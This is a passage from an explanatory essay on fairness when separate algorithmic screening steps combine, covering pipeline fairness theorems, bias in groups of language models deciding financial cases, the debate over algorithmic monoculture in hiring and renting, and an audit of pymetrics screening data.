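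If two applicants have chances p and q of passing each check, and the checks are independent, requiring two approvals instead of one changes the gap between their chances from p − q to (p − q)(p + q). The gap grows when p + q is greater than 1. For example, an applicant with a 90% chance at each check has an 81% chance of passing both, while an applicant with a 50% chance at each has a 25% chance, so the gap grows from 40 points to 56.

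A harder problem arises when the two checks have different standards of similarity. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten students with equal academic records, all admitted to a university. Two can already pay, five need help with a quarter of the tuition and three need help with all of it. The financial aid office has limited money, so it offers every student a full package with the same probability, p. Admissions and the aid office have each treated equal students equally, but the two who can already pay can attend with or without aid, while the other eight can attend only with probability p.

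In a close parallel from renting, suppose a screening company gives two equally reliable renters the same score, and the landlord accepts that score only with a larger deposit. The deposit is the same for both, but only one has the savings to pay it. Whether this is unfair depends on which standard should govern the final decision, and neither the screening company's standard nor the landlord's deposit policy settles that. If the standard is reliability, the two renters should have had equal chances.

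The final decision can violate its fairness standard even when every standard uses the same distances. Suppose a reference check, an income check and the final decision all allow two applicants' chances to differ by up to 20 points. One applicant has a 100% chance of passing each check and the other has an 80% chance. If the results are independent, their chances of passing both are 100% and 64%, a gap of 36 points. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such failures are possible whenever both components allow some difference between two people and the final standard allows no more than either component does.

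### Unfair parts can make a fair whole

The employer in the advertising example could correct for the retailer's effect. The retailer leaves the space free 40% of the time for Maya and 80% of the time for Leo. The employer could keep bidding for Maya at its usual rate of 50%, but skip half of its usual bids for Leo, which lowers his rate to 25%. Both would then see the job advert 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 for Maya and 0.8 × 0.25 for Leo).

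The system is now fair for the job, but an auditor who tested the employer's rule alone would find that it bids for Maya 50% of the time and for Leo 25%, although they are equally qualified. If the employer responded to this false alarm by removing the correction, the original unfairness would return. If the retailer stopped advertising, the corrected rule would become unfair.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system cannot safely establish either fairness or unfairness. Component tests do determine demographic parity under special conditions, but those conditions require considerable knowledge of the whole sequence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* points out that biases can cancel in the totals, producing equal outcomes, while the system still judges each group by different logic.

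### Ranking people within a changing pool

In the cases so far, each person's chance of passing a step has not depended on who else reached it. But an employer with one vacancy has to compare the candidates on its shortlist, so a strong candidate has a better chance on a weak list.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a cohort pipeline, in which one step selects a pool of people, the cohort, and the next scores each person within it. They assume that both steps are fair in the narrow sense that similar people have similar chances of entering a pool, and similar people in the same pool get similar scores.

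Suppose a recruitment vendor has eight candidates, three strong and five weaker. The distance between a strong and a weaker candidate is 0.8. The vendor splits the candidates into two lists of four and tosses a coin to decide which list to send to an employer with one job. The employer favours the strong candidates as much as individual fairness within the list allows.

| | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|
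| Strong candidates | Two, both from group B | One, from group A |
| Weaker candidates | Two | Three |
| Chance that the vendor sends this list | 50% | 50% |
| Each strong candidate's chance of the job if the vendor sends it | 50% | 85% |
| Each weaker candidate's chance if the vendor sends it | 0% | 5% |
| Each strong candidate's overall chance | 25% | 42.5% |

All eight candidates have the same chance of reaching the employer, and within a list, no two candidates' chances differ by more than 80 points. But the strong candidates from group B compete with each other, so each is much less likely to get the job than the equally strong candidate from group A.

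The gap in scores can be as large as the scale allows. Dwork and colleagues imagine dividing everyone into separate pools and choosing one pool at random. The scoring rule gives the maximum score of 1 to everyone in one favoured pool and 0 to everyone else. The selection step treats everyone alike, and so does the scoring step within each pool. Yet a person in the favoured pool can expect a score of 1 while an identical person in another pool can expect 0.

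Simple tests of each component miss this because they don't compare the strong candidates on list 1 with the one on list 2. A test of the vendor would count how often each candidate reached the employer and find no difference. A test of the employer would compare only people on the same list. Comparing the average quality of the lists would reveal the problem here, but not in general. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that matches each minority candidate with a slightly stronger majority candidate in the same pool. The pools can then have similar averages, even though the minority candidates nearly always rank below someone else.

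They also prove that such a scheme can be easy to disguise. A company can draw up a set of permitted pools for its own reasons, then find selection probabilities that make the choice among them individually fair. This works if similar people appear in a similar number of pools and some of the pools, taken together, include everyone exactly once.

Good intentions can lead to the same outcome. A company that has struggled to retain minority staff might put its most promising minority recruits on the same team for mutual support. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Eve are equally well qualified and work on a strong team, where each gets 35 units of their team's fixed bonus pool of 100. Frank is just as well qualified but is the strongest member of a weaker team, so he gets 57. If the company instead gives every member of a team an equal bonus based on the team's average quality, Alice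 and Eve get 60 each and Frank gets 40. Spreading talented minority staff across weaker teams would therefore raise their bonuses under the first policy but lower them under the second.

Random variation in the applicant pool is less of a concern. If Ana applies in a week when the other applicants are unusually strong, she may lose an apartment she would have got a week later. As long as similar renters are equally likely to face strong competition, their chances are still equal before anyone applies. Unfairness arises when some renters regularly face stronger competition than similar renters do.

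An end-to-end test would find the gap in the hiring example, but it could understate a similar gap elsewhere. Suppose two equally qualified people each have a 10% chance of being hired. Once hired, one has an 80% chance of promotion and the other 20%. Measured from the start, their chances of being hired and then promoted are 8% and 2%, a gap of only 6 points, but if both are hired, the gap is 60 points. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the comparison among people already selected matters more when a long time passes between the two decisions.

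### Repairs that separate vendors might use

Dwork and Ilvento's simplest repair, RandomizeThenClassify, applies when decisions compete for one place. For each person, the system picks one decision at random, using the same odds for everyone, and applies only that decision's rule. If the website gives the retailer and the employer equal odds, Maya and Leo each see the job advert 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time.

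The website can do this without the advertisers' cooperation, but it leaves the space empty more often. Maya's chance of seeing either advert falls from 80% to 55%, and Leo's from 60% to 35%. An advertising platform might not accept the lost income. A landlord couldn't sensibly use the method, because choosing at random between an identity check and a credit check would leave one of them undone.

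Correcting for an earlier step, as the employer did for the retailer, works when the later step is the only route to the outcome. If q is a person's chance of reaching the later step and q_min is the lowest chance anyone has, the company applies its normal rule with probability q_min ÷ q and otherwise gives the default answer, usually a refusal. Everyone then has the same chance, q_min, of reaching the later step and being judged by the normal rule.

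Separate vendors would find this difficult because the later company needs to know each person's chance of passing the earlier company's step. Dwork and Ilvento warn that competitors may not cooperate and that sharing the information could harm privacy. The correction also has to change whenever the earlier step does. If an earlier cut-off gives some people no chance, q_min is zero and the only way to equalise everyone's chances is to refuse everyone. Even when the lowest chance is 5%, the correction would reject most of the good applicants.

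Dwork and colleagues propose designing the selection step so that it stays fair under many possible scoring rules. The selecting company needs to know only how much a score could change from one pool to another, not exactly how a later company will score people. It then makes sure that similar people have similar chances of entering each kind of pool.

One version assumes that replacing a pool member with a similar person would change the treatment only slightly. The selecting company gives each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, with similar weights for similar people. It then tosses a coin for each candidate, biased according to their weight. If enough candidates pass, it draws the shortlist from them at random. Otherwise it starts again. In the hiring example, equal weights would give the three strong candidates the same chance of facing each other, so their overall chances of getting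 the job would be equal.

| Repair | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| RandomizeThenClassify | Someone who controls which decision rule runs | Fewer favourable decisions |
| Correction for an earlier step | Each person's chance of passing that step | Fewer favourable decisions, and a new correction after every change |
| Selection robust to later scoring | An agreed limit on how much the pool can affect scores | Less control over who is in each pool |

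The coin-tossing method can't guarantee a particular mix, such as two engineers and a designer. Dwork and colleagues have another method for structured pools, but it requires later scores to depend only on how many people of each quality level are in the pool. It also limits how far the selection rates of different quality levels can diverge. If later scoring can vary freely between pools, there may be no solution. In one of their examples, a company must choose two of three identical people. Fairness requires it to choose each pair a third of the time, but the later step gives both people in the first pair a score of 0, both in the second 0.5 and both in the third 1. The three people's average scores are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, counting zero when they are not chosen.

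Robust selection still looks the most practical for separate companies, because they could write the limit into a contract without sharing applicants' individual probabilities. The simplest limit would be a ban on scores that depend on the pool. Dwork and colleagues show that any individually fair selection step is then robust, provided both companies use the same measure of similarity. A tenant score based only on Ana's own file would comply with the ban. But an employer with one vacancy or a landlord with one apartment must still choose between people, so the contract could keep the pool from affecting the scores without making the final choice fair.

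### When AI models discuss an application

The theorems establish that fair parts can combine unfairly, but they give little idea of how large the effect would be in practice. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in groups of large language models that discussed financial cases. The researchers, most of them at Visa's Featurespace lab, used ten models from five companies.

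The models worked in groups of three, with 12 groups for one dataset and 8 for the other. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using 488 cases from a standard US dataset. The other was to predict whether a German bank customer was a high credit risk, using 763 cases. In one discussion format, the models commented on each other's answers from the start. In the other, each model wrote a draft before seeing the others' drafts. Discussion continued until all three models agreed or five rounds had passed.

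Madigan and colleagues then compared each group's bias with the bias of each member working alone. They measured bias as the difference between men and women in accuracy and in several types of error. Three groups illustrate the range of results on the income task.

| Models | Accuracy gap of each model alone (percentage points) | Accuracy gap after discussion (two formats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
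| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

The first group had a wider gap than any of its members, while the second had a narrower gap than any of its members. A buyer who knew only how each model performed on its own could not have known which result to expect.

Most combinations changed the accuracy gap little or reduced it slightly. The median change was a fall of 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task. The median gap in how often the models correctly identified positive cases fell by 80% on both tasks, but the median gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, rose by 6% and 10%. A few combinations did much worse, and the worst increased bias about tenfold.

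The tenfold figure sounds worse than it is. It appears to come from the group of GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the income task, the group had a precision gap of 25.6 points in one format. That is about eleven times the 2.3-point gap of its fairest member, Grok 4, alone, but slightly less than the 27.7-point gap of its most biased member, Claude Sonnet 4, alone.

Chance could also explain some of the results. With 488 people and accuracy of about 80%, an accuracy gap has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the models judged the same people, but precision is calculated only from the smaller number of people a model predicted to be high earners. With so few groups of models, the most extreme results rest on one or two comparisons. The published prompts told models working alone not to explain their answers, while models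 in a discussion had to give reasons, so some of the changes may come from the reasoning rather than the discussion.

The experiments are good evidence that testing models separately is not enough when they will decide together. They are much weaker evidence about a pipeline like Ana's, in which one company passes a record or a score to the next. The models in the experiments all received the same facts, predicted the same outcome and could revise their answers after receiving the others' answers. A credit bureau cannot revise its score after seeing how a screening company uses it. The experiments also left out purchased records, landlords' cut-offs and race, and they did not compare selection rates. The closest commercial equivalent would be a service in which several AI models assess an application and agree on a recommendation. A buyer of such a service should ask for tests of the final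 recommendation, because tests of the individual models could overstate or understate its bias.

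## One vendor serving many decision-makers: the theory and the dispute

Ana Torres's screening score is still 478 when she applies to a second landlord. If that landlord buys the same score and also requires 500, she pays another application fee and is rejected again.

Two landlords who buy different scores can still reject the same people if the vendors rely on the same record. The table compares groups of five landlords who reject 40% of applicants on average, and assumes that everyone applies to all five.

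| How the landlords decide | Share of applicants whom all five reject |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1% |
| Three share a score and a cut-off, and two decide independently | 6% |
| Separately, except that one shared record disqualifies 10% of applicants | 10% |
| With one score, and cut-offs that reject 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% | 20% |
| With one score and one cut-off | 40% |

The first figure is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 0.01. In the third row, each landlord rejects the 10% with the bad record and a third of everyone else, so almost everyone with no offer has the bad record. This row may be the most realistic for a market where competing vendors buy from the same broker. In the fourth row, a score too low for the most lenient landlord is too low for all the others.

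In both the first and last rows, the landlords make 3,000 offers for every 1,000 applicants. With independent decisions, 990 applicants get at least one offer, while with a shared score and cut-off, 600 get five offers each and 400 get none.

But each applicant needs only one apartment, and there may not be 990 to rent. If there are only 600, independent landlords would have to raise their cut-offs until each rejected about 83% of applicants, and 400 people would again be left without an apartment (0.83⁵ is about 0.4). Much of the dispute about algorithmic monoculture depends on whether the number of places is fixed in this way.

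### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Sharing a ranking can also hurt the employers who use it, even if it is more accurate than any of their own. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this with a model in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can use its own private ranking, made by a human evaluator, or a common ranking from a vendor. The common ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it they get the same list, whereas the errors in their private rankings are independent. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

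Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. Each private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the common ranking does so 60% of the time. The rest of each ranking follows the standard Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the common ranking |
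|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the common ranking | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gains by using the common ranking, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 61.8 each, although they would have got 62.1 if both had kept their private rankings.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms switch to the common ranking, the average value of the first hire rises from 71.4 to 73.6, but the average value of the second falls from 52.7 to 50.0. The second firm has to take the next name on a ranking whose errors may already have affected the first firm's choice, whereas a private evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

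Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first person on either list is better on average than the second person on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker competitor leaves better people behind.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate common ranking that both firms will adopt even though both end up worse off. The proof starts with a common ranking that is only as accurate as a human evaluator. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this ranking prefers to keep its own private one. If the common ranking were nearly perfect, the firm would switch, so at some accuracy in between, it does equally well with either. By the second condition, a firm with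 a private ranking does better when its rival also uses a private one. At this accuracy, both firms would therefore do better if both used private rankings than if they shared the common one. This is still true if the common ranking is slightly more accurate, but each firm then strictly prefers to use it.

The effect can be very small. In the example above, the loss is about 0.5%, and it would disappear if the common ranking put the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, where the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can also construct cases where some workers cost more than they produce and sharing turns a total gain into a loss. In some other standard ranking models, sharing makes no difference, or a firm does better by using the same list as its rival. The theorem shows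 that a more accurate product can make its buyers worse off as a group, but not that it usually will.

### Results for larger markets

We can learn little about applicants from the model because it has only two firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models many firms and applicants, with too few jobs for everyone. The firms agree on what makes a good applicant but can only estimate how good each one is. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each applicant, while under what Peng and Garg call polyculture, each firm makes its own independent estimate. Applicants take the best offer they get.

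The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find jobs in both cases. Applicants have several chances to get a high score under polyculture, so firms set a higher cut-off, as the independent landlords did when they had only 600 apartments.

Firms do better under polyculture. An applicant needs only one score above the cut-off, so her highest score decides whether she gets a job. If errors are rarely extreme, the highest of many scores separates strong applicants from weak ones quite reliably, and as the number of firms grows, almost all the jobs go to the best people. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate, so adding firms doesn't correct its mistakes.

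On average, though, applicants do better under monoculture. Anyone whose shared score is high enough gets an offer from every firm, so every successful applicant gets her first choice. Under polyculture, many successful applicants have to settle for a firm they like less. But strong applicants face a trade-off, because they are almost certain to find some job under polyculture and may find none under monoculture if the shared estimate of them is too low. The same trade-off would be a bad one for renters, who would risk homelessness for a better chance at a favourite apartment.

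Applying to more firms improves an applicant's chances only under polyculture, because under monoculture every firm uses the same score. This makes monoculture fairer to people who can afford only a few applications. But renters who don't know their landlords share a score may spend money on applications that cannot succeed. Peng and Garg do not model racial or socioeconomic bias in the shared score.

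Their model also assumes that the market fills every job. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026) drop this assumption by limiting how many interviews each firm can hold. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and a shared score gives one candidate a 90% chance of passing and another an 80% chance. If both firms interview the first candidate and would reach the same verdict, they make an average of 0.9 hires between them. If they interview different candidates, they average 1.7.

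A firm that expects its rival to interview the top candidate can raise its chance of a hire from 45% to 80% by interviewing the other one. Baek and colleagues prove that when firms reason this way, they spread out across the candidates. A firm might interview the top tenth and the third tenth but skip the second to avoid competition. When each firm can interview only a few people, the result is close to the best a central planner could achieve. If the firms all pursue the top scores instead, they collectively hire little more than one firm would alone.

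To spread out across candidates, firms need to know which ones their competitors are interviewing. Baek and colleagues show that even in a simple case, a firm might need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own results, so they suggest that the shared platform tell firms how much competition there is for each candidate. Without that information, a shared score could leave jobs unfilled and therefore more people jobless, at least until firms try again.

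*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) extends Jon Kleinberg's 2021 model to any number of firms and rankings. It proves that when each firm chooses the ranking that suits it best, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible assignment of rankings to firms.

The proof compares firms' actual choices with the best case. If at least half the value in the best case comes from people whom earlier firms hire anyway, the actual choices already capture that half. Otherwise, most of the value comes from people who are still available when a firm's turn comes. Each firm could switch to the ranking it would use in the best case. Since it chooses not to, its current ranking must serve it at least as well. The bound cannot be much improved, because in one of the paper's examples the best case is worth almost twice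 as much as the firms' actual choices.

Whether a possible loss of half is reassuring depends on what one feared. The bound also needs every hire to be worth at least zero, and every ranking to be at least as likely to put any two people in the right order as in the wrong one, whatever the positions of everyone else. A ranking that systematically puts strong candidates from one group below weaker candidates from another would break the second rule. Kleinberg and colleagues measure the violation with a number δ, where the right order must be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, and prove that the best case is then worth at most

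1 + 1 ÷ (1 − δ)²

times the actual result. With δ at 0 this is 2, and with δ at 0.5 it is 5. If rankings can be wrong in any way at all, the possible loss grows with the number of firms. The guarantee is therefore weakest for biased rankings. It also concerns the total value to employers, which could be high even if the same people were always left out.

### Why repeated exclusion might be a separate wrong

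The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that excluding the same people from many opportunities can be unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall, as summarised in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023). The people excluded need not belong to a group that discrimination law protects. An employer who rejects someone for an odd reason may do her little harm if other employers judge her differently. If they all use the same odd reason, she may have no work at all, even though each employer rejected her only once.

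In her talk *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion* (Creel, 2025), Creel argued that human mistakes are inevitable but usually differ from person to person, while a shared model can wrongly reject the same applicant again and again. She has also based the argument on contractualism, a theory in which a rule is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it. As *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes her reasoning, people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject the system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion without just moving it to other people. Creel would prefer that individual firms add some randomness to their screening. In earlier work, she and Hellman went further and suggested making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

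Jain and colleagues explain the harm using legal theorist Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place people must pass through to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. A tenant score is a severe bottleneck if every landlord in a city rejects anyone with a low score. It would be less severe if some landlords ignored the score or only asked low scorers for a larger deposit.

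They distinguish severity from legitimacy, which is whether the test is well justified. In one of Fishkin's examples, a society gives all its rewards to warriors, chosen by a contest at age sixteen. Even if the contest is accurate and all children get the same training, people with other talents can object that there is only one way to succeed. By the same reasoning, an accurate rent score with equal selection rates for every group might still be objectionable if it were the only way to get an apartment.

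The problem can be fixed without adding algorithms. Jain and colleagues consider several kinds of variety, including different models, criteria and decision-makers, and conclude that the only essential one is that different kinds of people actually get opportunities they value. Ten vendors would not achieve this if they all rejected the same renters, but a single algorithm could, for instance by using some randomness. The paper describes an imagined rich society where one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. This suggests judging a market by who repeatedly gets nothing rather than by how many vendors it has.

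### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated the dangers. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model, so he is familiar with the problem. They consider an extreme case in which algorithms do all the hiring and every firm uses the same full ranking, and reason that if this case is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too. They also count who gets a job rather than who passes the first screen, because human review is usually of little use to an applicant who is then rejected.

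One argument in the dispute is that a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, even when both use the same ranking. The runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the second and gets that job. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, 10 people end up without work whether or not the firms share a ranking. Critics who expect fewer people to be left out under polyculture, where firms use different rankings, often assume the same cut-off in both cases, which amounts to assuming there are more jobs.

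A second version of the objection concerns groups. A single algorithm is more likely to put all the members of one group at the bottom than 90 separate algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can miss out under polyculture without being at the bottom of any list. Someone whom every firm ranks second could get nothing if each firm has a different favourite. Which system is riskier depends on what one knows:

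| What is known about the algorithms | System more likely to exclude an entire group |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so every ranking is equally likely | Neither |
| Each one ranks some group at the very bottom | Monoculture |
| None of them ranks any group at the very bottom | Polyculture |

They see no obvious reason to consider any of these situations more realistic than the others. They also say discrimination may be easier to find and fix when outcomes depend on a single ranking rather than on many rankings and the order in which firms hire.

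Hedden and Raghavan dispute the argument that polyculture is fairer because it gives more people some chance. They answer that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that candidates with different qualifications don't have equal claims to a job. Even if fairness required chances in proportion to merit, a certain outcome could sometimes come closer to that than equal chances would. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer than giving them 50% each.

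The last version is about time, since a shared algorithm might leave the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any good algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance. They also show that polyculture can keep rejecting the same person even when rankings change. Suppose one firm ranks three people A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires one person. The firms hire A and C, and B gets nothing. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets nothing. If the firms shared a ranking, reversing it would give last year's rejected candidate a job. If many independent judgments together are more accurate, as Peng and Garg's model suggests, they may also keep picking the same people.

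Hedden and Raghavan also don't accept two worries about applicants' control over their results. The first is that people can't improve their chances if every firm uses the same score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would use things people can change, such as education. The second is that people will be tempted to raise a single score without becoming better workers. That is a real risk, but under polyculture people might also concentrate on gaming one firm's algorithm. An average of many scores would be harder to game, because a trick that works on one score would barely change the average.

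### The objections they take seriously

Hedden and Raghavan accept that firms lose information when they all rely on one signal, as the models of 2021 and 2023 imply, but they give three reasons to expect a smaller loss. Separate decision-makers often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of having many of them. Firms that can profit from better information have a reason to look for it. A vendor could also combine many algorithms into one, called an ensemble, and sell it to everyone.

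In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan tested the last idea, an ensemble that gives each candidate the average of all the firms' independent estimates. The ensemble led to the best hires, with polyculture a close second and an ordinary shared algorithm further behind. The ensemble did best because it used all the firms' information in every decision, while under polyculture each firm used only its own. The researchers concede that building an ensemble may be impractical, since someone would have to collect and pay for everything the separate firms know.

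Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling. Firms learn how good someone is only by hiring them. If a shared algorithm underrates a person early on, every firm may avoid her and nobody finds out that the estimate was wrong. With several separate algorithms, one may rate her highly enough for a firm to hire her. In a simple model of people repeatedly choosing between two uncertain options, they prove that over a long enough period, a single pool of shared information is more likely to miss the better option than several separate pools.

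Hiring is different because two firms can't employ the same person, so some must try candidates further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture, both in the quality of the hires and in how well an observer could identify the best candidates afterwards. An ensemble made better hires than either and was about as good as polyculture at identifying the best candidates. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the information objections count against some kinds of monoculture but not against monoculture in general.

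In lending, the exploration problem resembles the trap of having a thin credit file. A lender with a different model might approve a borrower whom the others refuse, and her repayments would then improve the records the other lenders use. If every lender relies on the same cautious score, she may never get that first loan.

### Is the number of places fixed?

Hedden and Raghavan's main argument works best where places are scarce and get filled. A city has a limited number of apartments each month, and a landlord who rejects everyone loses rent, so a shared score probably affects who gets housed more than how many people do. But Ana's landlord uses a cut-off of 500 instead of taking the best applicant available, so the apartment may stay empty for a while if nobody reaches 500.

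The argument is weaker for loans. Hedden and Raghavan say that creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. But a bank can often raise more money if it finds more good borrowers, or buy bonds if it finds fewer. A shared score that underrates some borrowers could therefore reduce the total number of loans as well as change who gets them.

Their extreme case may also be less extreme than it looks, because many screening products mainly sort people into those recommended and those not recommended. An employer with a full ranking can move on to the next name when stronger candidates find jobs elsewhere. But an applicant below a pass mark stays below it, and the next employer that uses the same model may never look at her. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found 42 models from the vendor pymetrics that screened applicants for more than one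 company.

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, it matters who gets them. In Peng and Garg's model, monoculture is more likely than polyculture to leave out people whom firms would have hired had they known every applicant's true value. A good applicant who gets no offers therefore has a reasonable complaint, even though someone else would have gone without a job under polyculture.

### Can applicants change what the algorithm uses?

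Hedden and Raghavan describe two extreme cases. They call a monoculture in which one firm forwards an applicant's scores to the next a very strict version, and an algorithm that uses only unchangeable facts a caricature. Some real products come close to the first case. Bommasani and colleagues report that pymetrics scored applicants on a set of online games and reused the results for any other job they applied for within 330 days. Someone who played badly because she was ill could not simply try again at the next company. However, different jobs could use different models, so the same results did not always lead to the same recommendation.

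Renters can change some of their inputs but not others. Ana could pay her medical bill, which might raise her score within months, but she can't undo the eviction filing or make vendors count her rent payments. Hedden and Raghavan are probably right about what a well-designed algorithm would do, but their argument is much less reassuring when applied to products that rely on old records.

### Would separate decisions be independent?

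Creel's argument assumes that human mistakes vary, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that people share prejudices, citing research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. There is some evidence for Creel's assumption. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the share of applicants whom every company rejected was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

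Independent decisions can still be prejudiced. Suppose five landlords decide separately, but each rejects 20% of group A and 60% of group B. If the groups are the same size, each landlord rejects 40% of applicants overall. About 0.03% of group A and 7.8% of group B get no offers, so a member of group B is about 240 times as likely to end up with none. If the landlords instead shared a score that rejected 40% of each group, and kept their cut-offs fixed, they would treat the groups equally but leave 40% of both with no offers. Critics of monoculture and critics of human prejudice could both cite this example, the first for the number of people left with no offers and the second for the gap between the groups.

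In tenant screening, the alternative to one vendor may be several vendors who buy the same court records. Their scores would have little of the independence that makes polyculture attractive in the models, and combining them would keep any error they all share. Market pressure may also be weak, since a landlord with four apartments has little reason to pay for new information about overlooked applicants, as a large employer might.

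Randomness would help even if every vendor used the same record. Suppose five landlords share a score and a cut-off that rejects 40% of applicants, and each landlord independently accepts a random tenth of those below it. The share of applicants rejected by all five falls from 40% to about 24% (0.4 × 0.9⁵). If there are enough apartments, more people find homes, though landlords take on some riskier tenants. If there are too few, each person accepted at random takes a place from someone with a higher score. Randomness would then change who is excluded without reducing the number, which is not enough for Creel's contractualist argument in a single round. Over several years, it could still prevent the same people from being left out every time.

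## What has been measured about repeated rejection

An employer's records usually cover only its own decisions, so they cannot show whether other employers rejected the same people. A vendor that screens for many employers can track an applicant from job to job. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from such a vendor, pymetrics, for the first study of one vendor's real screening decisions across many employers.

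The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. An anonymous ID linked each person's applications. About 84% of applicants applied only once, but more than 500,000 applied at least twice. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information but could not veto their findings.

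### How the models worked

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job apart from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Applicants therefore did well if they played like the current staff, whether or not that had much to do with being good at the job.

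On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that recruiters seldom considered anyone the model did not recommend, and count those people as rejected. This is reasonable for such large pools, but they had no data on whom employers interviewed or hired.

### Gaps that pooled figures hide

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no racial gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but not when they tested each position separately.

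| Group | Applications recommended | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) |

A position counts as having adverse impact on a group if its selection rate for that group fails the four-fifths rule and the gap is statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so the researchers used a stricter significance threshold to limit them. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6% instead of 10.62%.

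These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

Pooling results across positions can hide a large gap at one of them. Suppose a vendor has a model for each of ten positions, and each position has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Nine of the models recommend 55% of A and 54% of B, but the tenth recommends 60% of A and 30% of B. The impact ratio is 0.50 for the tenth position but 0.93 for all ten pooled. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but selects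 men and women at equal rates overall.

They argue that auditors should test each position, because US guidelines on discrimination apply job by job. This is persuasive, since whether an applicant is rejected depends on the model for that particular job, not on the vendor's average. But many positions have too little data to test. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and could calculate a result for Black applicants at just 772 of the 1,746 positions.

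Chance probably doesn't explain the pattern. The group with the highest selection rate at a position has that rate partly by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio. But that would affect white and Hispanic applicants too, and their ratios almost never fell below the threshold.

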